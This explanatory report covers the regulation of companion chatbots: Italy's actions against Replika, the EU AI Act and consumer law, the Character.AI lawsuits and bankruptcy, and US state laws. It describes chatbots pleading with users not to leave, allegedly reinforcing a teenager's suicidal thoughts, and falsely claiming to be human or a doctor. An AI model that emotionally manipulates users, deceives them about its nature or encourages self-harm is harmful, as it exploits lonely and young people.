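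A ruling in another case may affect the appeal. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. The court held that the Garante had lost the power to impose the fine because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop". Under this rule, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, after the Italian proceedings began but before the Garante issued its decision that November. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before 15 February, but the court said it should have transferred the whole case to Ireland. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

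Luka made a related claim in May 2023, when it told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands and that staff there took part in decisions about data. The Garante rejected this because Luka named no Dutch company, gave no address and supplied no documents, and because its terms of service mentioned only Delaware and San Francisco. If Luka can now prove that it had a Dutch establishment before April 2025, the reasoning in the OpenAI case would help it considerably. If it can't, the one-stop shop does not apply and the Garante had jurisdiction over users in Italy. A court could therefore decide the appeal on company records, without ruling on how Luka treated Replika's users.

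### Why a privacy law came first

In early 2023 the GDPR was the most practical law available. The AI Act was still a draft, and no EU law dealt specifically with companion chatbots. The Garante already had the power to act within days, and the GDPR applied even to a company with no office in Italy. Companion chatbots are also unusually exposed to privacy law because their memories store personal data, some of it about health and sexuality.

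The authority also did not have to prove that anyone had come to harm. It could show that an app had no age check just by opening the sign-up page. If it had tried to prove in 2023 that Replika caused emotional dependence, it would have had very little evidence.

Urgent orders under the GDPR have changed chatbots more than fines have. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT in 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check, and a way to opt out of having one's data used for training. The article calls the OpenAI fine Europe's only final GDPR decision on the launch period of generative AI, but this overlooks the Replika fine. Luka also changed Replika's sign-up process while it was blocked in Italy and wanted to return, two years before it was fined. The Garante found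 that Luka added age checks only after the order. Luka disputed this and said that its mobile app already had an age gate.

The GDPR is weak here because a company can comply with it without changing the relationship between chatbot and user. Even if Luka translated its policy into Italian, set out its legal bases and checked every user's age reliably, Replika could still answer a goodbye with an emotional appeal. Robert Grosvenor, a managing director at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, saw a similar gap at the time of the block. He said in Inquirer Technology's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* that age verification might protect some of the most vulnerable groups but would not deal with other risks of AI services, such as bias and discrimination.

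### The removal of erotic role-play

In the same month as the block, Replika's characters stopped taking part in erotic role-play. The change affected users well beyond Italy. Characters that had exchanged sexual messages with users for months or years now refused or changed the subject.

Julian De Freitas and three co-authors studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They treated the update as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that let them compare users before and after it. They found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. The stronger this feeling, the more users mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. The researchers confirmed the pattern in experiments. In further studies, users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and would mourn its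 loss more than the loss of other products they owned.

These results suggest that losing a companion is different from an ordinary change to an app. They don't show how many of Replika's users grieved or for how long, and grief doesn't necessarily mean lasting damage to mental health. The study also concerns a character that changed overnight but kept its name and face, which may be stranger for users than an app closing.

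Italy's order did not require the change, though many people assume it did. The order covered only users in Italy, who lost all access to Replika once Luka blocked it there. The June 2023 conditions did not ban sexual content for adults either.

Luka's letters to the Garante are some evidence of a link. On 31 March 2023 the company listed the steps it had taken in connection with the order, including limiting sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February. In June it offered to reopen in Italy with a free version and a paid romantic version, neither of them sexual. A payment card would serve as an additional age check for the paid version.

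The cut-off date of 1 February was one day before the order. Luka may have already decided on the change, or it may have chosen the date as a convenient line between old and new customers. The press reports that led the Garante to act may also have persuaded Luka that sexual content was a liability, in which case the block and the update had a common cause. The order probably added to the pressure on the company, but the public record does not establish that it caused the change.

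The Garante's own measure had a similar problem. It required Luka to stop at once, with no warning period for existing users and no way for them to save their conversations. The measure was meant to work quickly, and children were using the app. But adults in Italy who relied on Replika lost it without notice, as users in China would lose companions in 2026. A regulator can reduce this harm by closing registration immediately and giving existing adult users a few weeks, provided that it can tell which users are adults, which nobody could do in February 2023.

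### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest continuing duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and companionship is not one of them. Two of the prohibitions in Article 5 could still cover companion AI. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

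Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. Both bans also apply if the harm is reasonably likely but has not occurred.

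In a hypothetical case, a healthy man of forty says goodnight to his romantic chatbot at eleven. The chatbot replies that it gets frightened alone and begs him to stay. He stays, and this happens most nights for a year.

The chatbot is clearly an AI system on the EU market. An authority would have to show that its plea was purposefully manipulative or deceptive, since the man reads every word and the plea is therefore not subliminal. The plea would probably meet this description if the company instructed its character to beg. This is less clear if the model picked up the habit from its training text. Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, which do not bind courts, a system can count as manipulative even if nobody intended it to manipulate. On an app where users write the characters, a company might also argue that the plea came from a user, though it still controls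 the model and could filter such replies.

The chatbot could instead be called deceptive, because it claims a fear that, as far as anyone knows, it does not have. The company would reply that its customer knows he is talking to software and has chosen a kind of fiction. That reply is more convincing for a customer who treats the app as a game than for one who believes the character suffers when he leaves.

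The authority must next show that the plea materially distorted the man's behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision, and that he made a decision he otherwise would not have made. The farewell experiments described earlier support the second point, since manipulative replies kept people chatting. They offer less support for the first, because many participants repeated that they wanted to leave, which suggests that they could still judge the situation. Someone who had been attached to the character for a year might find that harder, but nobody has tested this.

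Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. In the farewell experiment, the reply that held people longest added about 82 seconds to a chat. Repeated every night for a year, that would add up to a little over eight hours, which is hardly significant harm. The Act's preamble allows an authority to count harm that accumulates over time, and it does not require that the company intended the harm. If the man slept badly for months, withdrew from his friends or spent money he could not afford, the case would be much stronger. The authority would still have to show that the pleas caused these effects, and not the loneliness that may have brought him to the app. On current evidence, a case about an average adult would probably fail on this element.

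The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, but it covers only certain kinds of vulnerability. A fifteen-year-old qualifies by age, and long-term depression may count as a disability. Loneliness and recent bereavement fit poorly under "social or economic situation", for which the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. A lonely widower is therefore probably outside this ban, even though he may be more susceptible to a pleading chatbot than most teenagers.

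The Commission's guidelines are somewhat helpful to a regulator in the case of the fifteen-year-old, because the Commission recognises in them that a system which simulates emotion with children can foster unhealthy attachment and manipulate how long they stay. The regulator still has to prove that significant harm happened or was reasonably likely. In her case, conversation logs, records of when she was online and testimony from her family could supply that proof.

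Article 5 therefore suits extreme cases, such as a character that threatens suicide to stop a vulnerable user from leaving, but not the ordinary clinginess that researchers have measured in popular apps.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying several parts of the Act, including a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, which would be delayed for systems already on the market, but it did not propose delaying the chatbot duty.

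The company must tell users clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't have to repeat this, or say it at all where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Replika presents itself as an AI companion, so it may already comply. The rule is more useful where a character with a human name and photograph contacts someone on a messaging service, or insists that it is a real person.

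There is little reason to expect Article 50 to reduce dependence, since people can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial. Its disclosure duty serves the different but worthwhile aim of protecting people from being misled about what they are talking to.

The Act also requires that people be told when a companion analyses their voice or face to infer emotion. This duty does not apply when a companion infers sadness from typed messages, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. Most companion conversations take place in text, so the duty does not cover the most common way these products infer a user's mood.

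### The Parliament's call for a minimum age

On 26 November 2025 the European Parliament called for a common minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 15 would be able to use them with a parent's consent. The resolution passed by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. It is not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, but it put AI companions alongside social media in a debate that had rarely included them.

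Italy had already passed its own law in September 2025, which requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. The law covers AI in general, so the same rule applies to a homework assistant and an AI romantic partner.

The Replika case suggests that a European minimum age would need more than self-reported ages to work. Two years after the block, Luka's age gate still relied on the date of birth users typed. In July 2025 the Commission released a prototype age-verification app that lets people prove they are old enough without revealing their identity. Such a tool could remove the easiest ways around an age gate, but the EU would still have to decide which products count as companions.

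### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU could also use the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005. It bans aggressive practices that use undue influence to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice, leading them to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. According to Commission guidance from 2021, these decisions can include continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling further through a feed.

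An authority applying this test to the man who says goodnight at eleven would have to show undue pressure and a decision to stay that he would not otherwise have made. The farewell experiments measured something very close to that. The authority would not have to show that the pleas harmed his health. The company could answer that a few sentimental words do not significantly limit an adult's freedom to close an app, and that undue influence means abusing a position of power over the consumer. Even so, the directive seems a better fit than Article 5 for the replies found in popular apps.

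The Commission wants to update this area of law with a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2025 public consultation included addictive design, manipulative interfaces, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. All of these matter to companion apps that reward daily use and sell monthly plans. A specific ban on design that obstructs users who try to leave would be easier to enforce than a general test of undue influence, because an inspector could check for such design directly.

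No such duty exists yet. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, but it will not be binding until the Parliament and the national governments agree on a text, and companies usually get time to adapt after that. At the end of 2026, an authority that wants to act against a chatbot that pleads with users in Europe has to use the 2005 directive, the GDPR or the narrow prohibitions in the AI Act.

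## The Character.AI lawsuits and bankruptcy

Italy's regulator could block Replika without showing that it had hurt anyone. In the United States, which has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, the first serious pressure on a companion chatbot came from a mother who sued Character.AI, blaming its chatbot for her son's death. They settled confidentially, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

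### The claims in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. (Daniel De Freitas is not Julian De Freitas, who studied chatbot farewells.) The company's app, Character.AI, let teenagers hold open-ended conversations with its characters until late 2025.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. According to a Tech Policy Press summary of her complaint, she also said that his mental health declined soon after he began using the app, and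 that a character kept bringing up suicide after he had first mentioned it.

Garcia relied mainly on three legal theories:

- **Strict product liability.** A company that sells a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. Garcia said that the app's design was dangerous.
- **Negligence.** She said the company had failed to take reasonable care of the minors who used the app.
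- **Deceptive and unfair practices.** A Florida consumer statute forbids companies to mislead customers or treat them unfairly.

To win on either of the first two, she would have had to prove that the app contributed to her son's death. No jury ever considered that question, which would have required reading his conversations and hearing what else was happening in his life. Statistics about chatbot users could not have settled it.

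Two Texas families also sued in December 2024, in a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). Garcia's lawyers later filed more cases in Colorado and New York, which they list in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*.

### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then give her a remedy. On 21 May 2025 Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also kept Google in the case for allegedly helping to develop the technology.

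According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge's decision treats Character.AI as a product if the defect lies in the app's design, but not if it lies in the ideas or expressions within the app. Courts have long been reluctant to treat the contents of a book or film as a defective product. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, while a single cruel sentence from a character looks more like expression. A character that begs users to stay is harder to classify, because the company may have tuned the model to be clingy, but the clinginess consists entirely of words.

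The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the lawsuit. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", the Associated Press reported. According to the legal news service MLex, the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by an AI system should count as speech. Conway left the question open until the parties had gathered evidence.

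She therefore did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, which would have helped the company if she had later decided that the output was speech.

Free-speech advocates disliked the decision. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, called Conway's analysis cursory and said that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar complaint. These critics have a point about older media, though a novel doesn't reply to an individual child as a chatbot can. A higher court might have resolved the matter, but defendants have no automatic right to appeal this kind of ruling immediately, and the case settled first. Other judges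 may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### The settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. The court closed Garcia's case that month while the parties finalised the agreement, and the final dismissal came in October.

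No court has found that Character.AI caused a child's death or that its design was defective. The settlements do not establish whether the company was at fault, because a company may settle to avoid legal fees, bad publicity or the risk of a large verdict. They also prevented a trial that might have made internal documents and complete chat logs public.

The agreements covered individual families and did not stop new claims. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that they created no fund for other users and that litigation kept growing during 2026.

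### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced guardrails for children and suicide prevention resources, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Lauren Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

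This removed the feature at the centre of the lawsuits, at least on paper. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that follows disputes over AI, describes a later court filing in which state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, pointed out the restriction's limits. The restriction works only for minors whom the company correctly identifies, users can get around it, and it doesn't cover Stories, another feature of the app. It is also voluntary, so the company or a later owner could reverse it at any time.

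Nobody has published a study of what happened to the teenagers who lost their characters. Some may have gone back to spending time with friends or getting more sleep, and others may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards. Replika's users mourned companions that changed overnight, so Character.AI's decision may have hurt some of the people it was meant to protect, even if it was right overall.

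### State investigations and Kentucky's suit

Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. The Texas Attorney General examined it and fourteen other companies under two state laws on children's safety and data privacy. According to Character.AI's chief executive, 46 states and territories were investigating the company by October 2026.

On 8 January 2026, the same week that news of the family settlements broke, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General named the company and both founders as defendants. Like the families, Kentucky accused the company of leading children to self-harm, but it also brought claims under the state's data protection law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says these claims concern the lack of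 age gates, parental consent and identity checks. Kentucky also alleged that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

Kentucky asked for damages and for a court order that would change the company's practices. Such an order could bind the company for years, whereas a private settlement may do nothing for other users. The court had not issued the order when the company filed for bankruptcy.

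In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board took separate action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. Several states had tried to negotiate safety and privacy terms with Character.AI, but the talks failed.

### Why the company ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating, and possibly sell its assets, while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and potential investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens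 Now to Your User Data?* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the figures from the declaration that the news site 404 Media reported. The monthly averages for 2026 below are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Item | US$ million a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
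| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue, best month | 2.8 |
| All revenue, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Even if every month of 2026 had matched the company's best month for revenue, its computing and staff costs would have exceeded revenue by more than $4 million a month, before legal fees. The shortfall also predated the lawsuits. In 2024 computing cost more than two and a half times the best month's revenue, and Garcia did not sue until October of that year.

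The figures also give a rough upper limit on the legal bills. If revenue in August 2026 had equalled the record, all costs other than computing and staff, including lawyers and office rent, would have totalled about $4 million to $5 million that month. Revenue was probably lower, in which case these other costs were lower too. Jason Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) that the company conceded the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

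The lawsuits may have done more damage by putting off investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more, and Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. If investors then stayed away for fear of lawsuits, the claims helped to bankrupt a company that was already losing money. But investors also had other reasons to hesitate, since Google had rehired both founders and the number of monthly users had fallen from 20 million to about 12 million. The restriction on minors presumably caused part of that fall, which would be an indirect effect of the lawsuits, but the company also added advertising and switched to cheaper models in those years.

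Computing costs and weak revenue are therefore enough to explain why Character.AI needed a rescue. The lawsuits help explain why it didn't get one, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the company's own account.

### The auction

Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. The licence does not include users' data or chats. A year before the offer, Disney had ordered the company to stop using Disney characters.

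On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to make the opening bid for the rest of the business, the app and its user data, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. Smirks and Pangs had been set up in Delaware the day before, and the company wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret. Judge Brendan Shannon approved it as lead bidder in late November on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Maggie Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

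Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won the licence at its original price. Shannon still has to approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

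### The dispute over chat histories

In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the opening terms for the app's sale. The sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to people who had given an age under 18. It also included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the coalition said the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data.

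These terms were deliberate. Attorneys general had sent the court nine conditions in October, including a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale and limits on using chats to train models. Luis Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the company's 48-page draft contract left out all nine.

American bankruptcy law gives users some protection, but much of it depends on what the failed company promised. If its privacy policy forbade the transfer of personal data, the sale must fit the policy, or the court must approve it after hearing from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on how the sale would affect users. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general quoted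 another line of the policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A user could reasonably have read that as a promise that nobody would ever auction the chats.

At a hearing on 30 October, Shannon encouraged the company to consider appointing an ombudsman but did not require it to. He later ordered the appointment, and Lucy Thomson took up the role on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

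The company has since said that no account of a user under 18, and no data linked to such an account, will go to Smirks and Pangs. It probably made this concession because of pressure from the states, but the exclusion has gaps. According to the attorneys general, Character.AI did not check ages properly between 2022 and 2025, so it has probably filed many children's chats under adult accounts. The announcement also does not address people who were minors when they wrote and have since turned 18, such as someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2023 and is now 19.

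Bryan Jones argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026) that deleting the chats may not remove them from the models trained on them, since a model can sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data. The company says in its documentation that it trains on users' conversations. Jones and the attorneys general cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models as well as improperly obtained data. In 2022, for instance, it required WW International to do this over a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13. A similar order here would be practical only if someone could tell which models used which chats. The company told its prospective buyer that it had kept records of this, and the court could have an expert inspect them before the sale.

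The company argues that adults' data has to move with the app so that they can keep their accounts, characters and conversations. This is a serious argument because, although deleting the histories would protect users' privacy, it would also erase the companion's memory of them, which some would experience as a loss. A fairer arrangement would let each user choose before the transfer whether their data moves, and would bind the buyer to the old privacy policy. Users can already delete their accounts or export their data, but someone who stopped using the app in 2024 may not know that it is for sale.

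States have fought over intimate data in bankruptcy before, filing *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025) in the genetic-testing company 23andMe's case in June 2025. Chat logs raise an additional difficulty because removing names may not make them anonymous, as with Replika's training snippets, and a full history can expose other people the user discussed.

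A privacy policy therefore gives users weak protection when the company needs cash and may soon cease to exist, which is when they need it most. A law could require companion app companies to plan for this while they are still solvent, for example by deleting old chats on a schedule and giving users a say before any transfer of their data.

### What the lawsuits achieved

The lawsuits increased scrutiny of the company, since Garcia's case prompted several of the state investigations. They probably also made the app safer for minors. The company made its first safety changes on the day Garcia sued, and the ban on open-ended chat followed about half a year after the ruling that let her case proceed. By then regulators and state legislatures were also pressing the company, so it is unclear how much the families' lawsuits contributed to the ban. The lawsuits may also have influenced competitors.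 Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies have changed their policies to prepare for investigations.

Liability can also work before the science is settled. One family with one set of chat logs forced a company to defend its design when researchers had run no trials of companion chatbots with minors. But a lawsuit usually starts after someone has been badly hurt, and a settlement leaves other companies unsure which design choices the law forbids.

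The threat of damages is also a weaker deterrent to a company with no money. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, and people with unresolved claims have to share what is left with other creditors. The two winning bids include about $45 million in cash, roughly five months of Character.AI's recent losses. Having Google as a defendant may have helped the families who settled in January, since Google could pay whatever happened to Character.AI.

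According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI is also seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. Smirks and Pangs would still be liable for harm that the app causes under its ownership. But the restriction on minors is a company policy, which Smirks and Pangs could drop unless the court makes it a condition of the sale or a state law requires it.

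## Companion chatbot laws in American states

Two states had already passed companion chatbot laws when Character.AI settled with the families in January 2026. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's, usually called SB 243, at the start of 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to tell at least some users that they are talking to software. Neither prevents a chatbot from professing love or pleading with a user to stay. In September and October 2026 the two states' governors signed second laws that restrict such behaviour towards children.

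### New York's first law

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A product must do all three to qualify. The law also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT doesn't meet the definition or that it is exempt, so the law probably doesn't protect a teenager who confides in a general-purpose chatbot every night.

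*Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

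These duties cover users of every age. The law has no separate rules for minors, so a company doesn't have to find out how old its users are.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", regardless of its maker's intentions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can't discuss sensitive or unrelated subjects, and simple voice-activated speakers. It appears to cover ChatGPT, because people use it for much more than productivity.

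Adults are entitled to less notice than in New York. A company has to disclose that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, so an app that clearly labels its characters as AI may never have to notify an adult. The company still has to tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The crisis protocol is a condition of operating at all, as in New York, but a Californian company must also publish the details on its website. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it has three further duties:

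- to disclose that the user is interacting with AI;
- to show a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break;
- to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

A company that never asks a user's age can avoid most of these duties, because they depend on what it knows about the user's age. The reminders also come only every three hours, so someone who used Character.AI for the reported average of 80 minutes a day would never see one.

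From 1 July 2027, companies must give California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of the crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols. The office will publish the data. The counts would be useful, but a low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the software failed to detect it. One person could also account for many referrals.

### Who can go to court

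SB 243 gives a private right of action to anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation. They can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the first law. *Enforcement* (New York State Senate, 2025) sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

Suppose a company knows that a user is 17, and he chats for seven hours without a pause every day for thirty days. He should get two reminders a day but never gets any, so he misses sixty in all. In California, he would first have to show that the missing reminders caused him some concrete harm, which would be difficult. If he did, and the court counted each missed reminder as a violation, he could claim $60,000 without proving how much he had lost. In New York, he could only complain to the attorney general,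 who could seek a penalty of up to $450,000 for the month, none of which would go to him.

One clear advantage of the New York model is that the attorney general can act when a company is only "about to" break the law, before anyone has been hurt. But nobody else can enforce the law if the attorney general has other priorities. In California, injured users can sue without waiting for an official to act, though they usually need a lawyer who thinks the case is worth taking.

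### The spread to twelve states

By July 2026 ten more states had passed companion chatbot laws, most recently Hawaii, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. In its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year.

California's SB 243 was the first of these laws to protect minors specifically, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), and every later state except Rhode Island has followed its example. The comparison below draws mainly on Tobey and colleagues.

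| State | In force | Chatbots covered | Extra protection for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (first law) | 2025 | Designed to simulate a relationship | None |
| California (SB 243) | 2026 | Able to sustain a relationship | If the company knows the user's age |
| Hawaii | 2026 | Able to sustain a relationship; no business exemption | Yes |
| Oregon | 2027 | Able to sustain a relationship | If the company knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor |
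| Washington | 2027 | Able to sustain a relationship | Yes |
| Georgia | 2027 | Able to sustain a relationship | Yes; must estimate age where sexual content is a risk |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Able to sustain a relationship | None |
| Colorado | 2027 | Any that simulates human conversation | Yes; must estimate age |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Any that simulates human conversation | No access if certain harmful interactions are foreseeable |
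| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Any that simulates human conversation | Yes |

Most states require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies, but Connecticut forbids a company from offering minors a chatbot if the company could foresee that it is capable of giving such replies. Since a language model can produce almost any sentence, a strict reading would keep companies from offering minors most chatbots on the market.

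Washington protects adults more than the other states do, because companies there must stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. Several states also forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this ban to other professions, including dietitians and lawyers.

The crisis protocols differ in how much they require after the first referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law specifies using "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what to do when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Tobey and colleagues found an indirect reference to clinical practice in only one other law, Hawaii's, which requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but California's SB 243 has the same requirement.

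### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The State Assembly had passed it unanimously over opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits companies from giving users under 18 a chatbot with features that:

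- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions without being asked;
- use health or personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session;
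- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general specifies by regulation;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults;
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

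The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language. An assistant for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't discuss other topics, so ChatGPT is covered. The law doesn't include the first law's exemption for products marketed as work tools.

New York's 2025 law defined an AI companion partly by its unprompted questions about emotions, and S9051B now prohibits chatbots from asking minors such questions. A chatbot that follows S9051B with a child therefore can't be an AI companion under the 2025 definition. In effect, New York has banned companions for minors but still allows them a rather impersonal assistant.

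The age rule also affects adults, because a company may provide the prohibited features only to users who are not known minors and whose age it has checked with an approved method. Everyone else must get the restricted version. The company may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of age assurance, including one that doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

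In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected to an earlier draft of the law and pointed to an apparent contradiction that remains in the final version. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, yet it requires the company to check everyone's age. The two provisions can work together, because a company that checks properly but gets the wrong answer lacks actual knowledge and is protected, though the drafting is still confusing.

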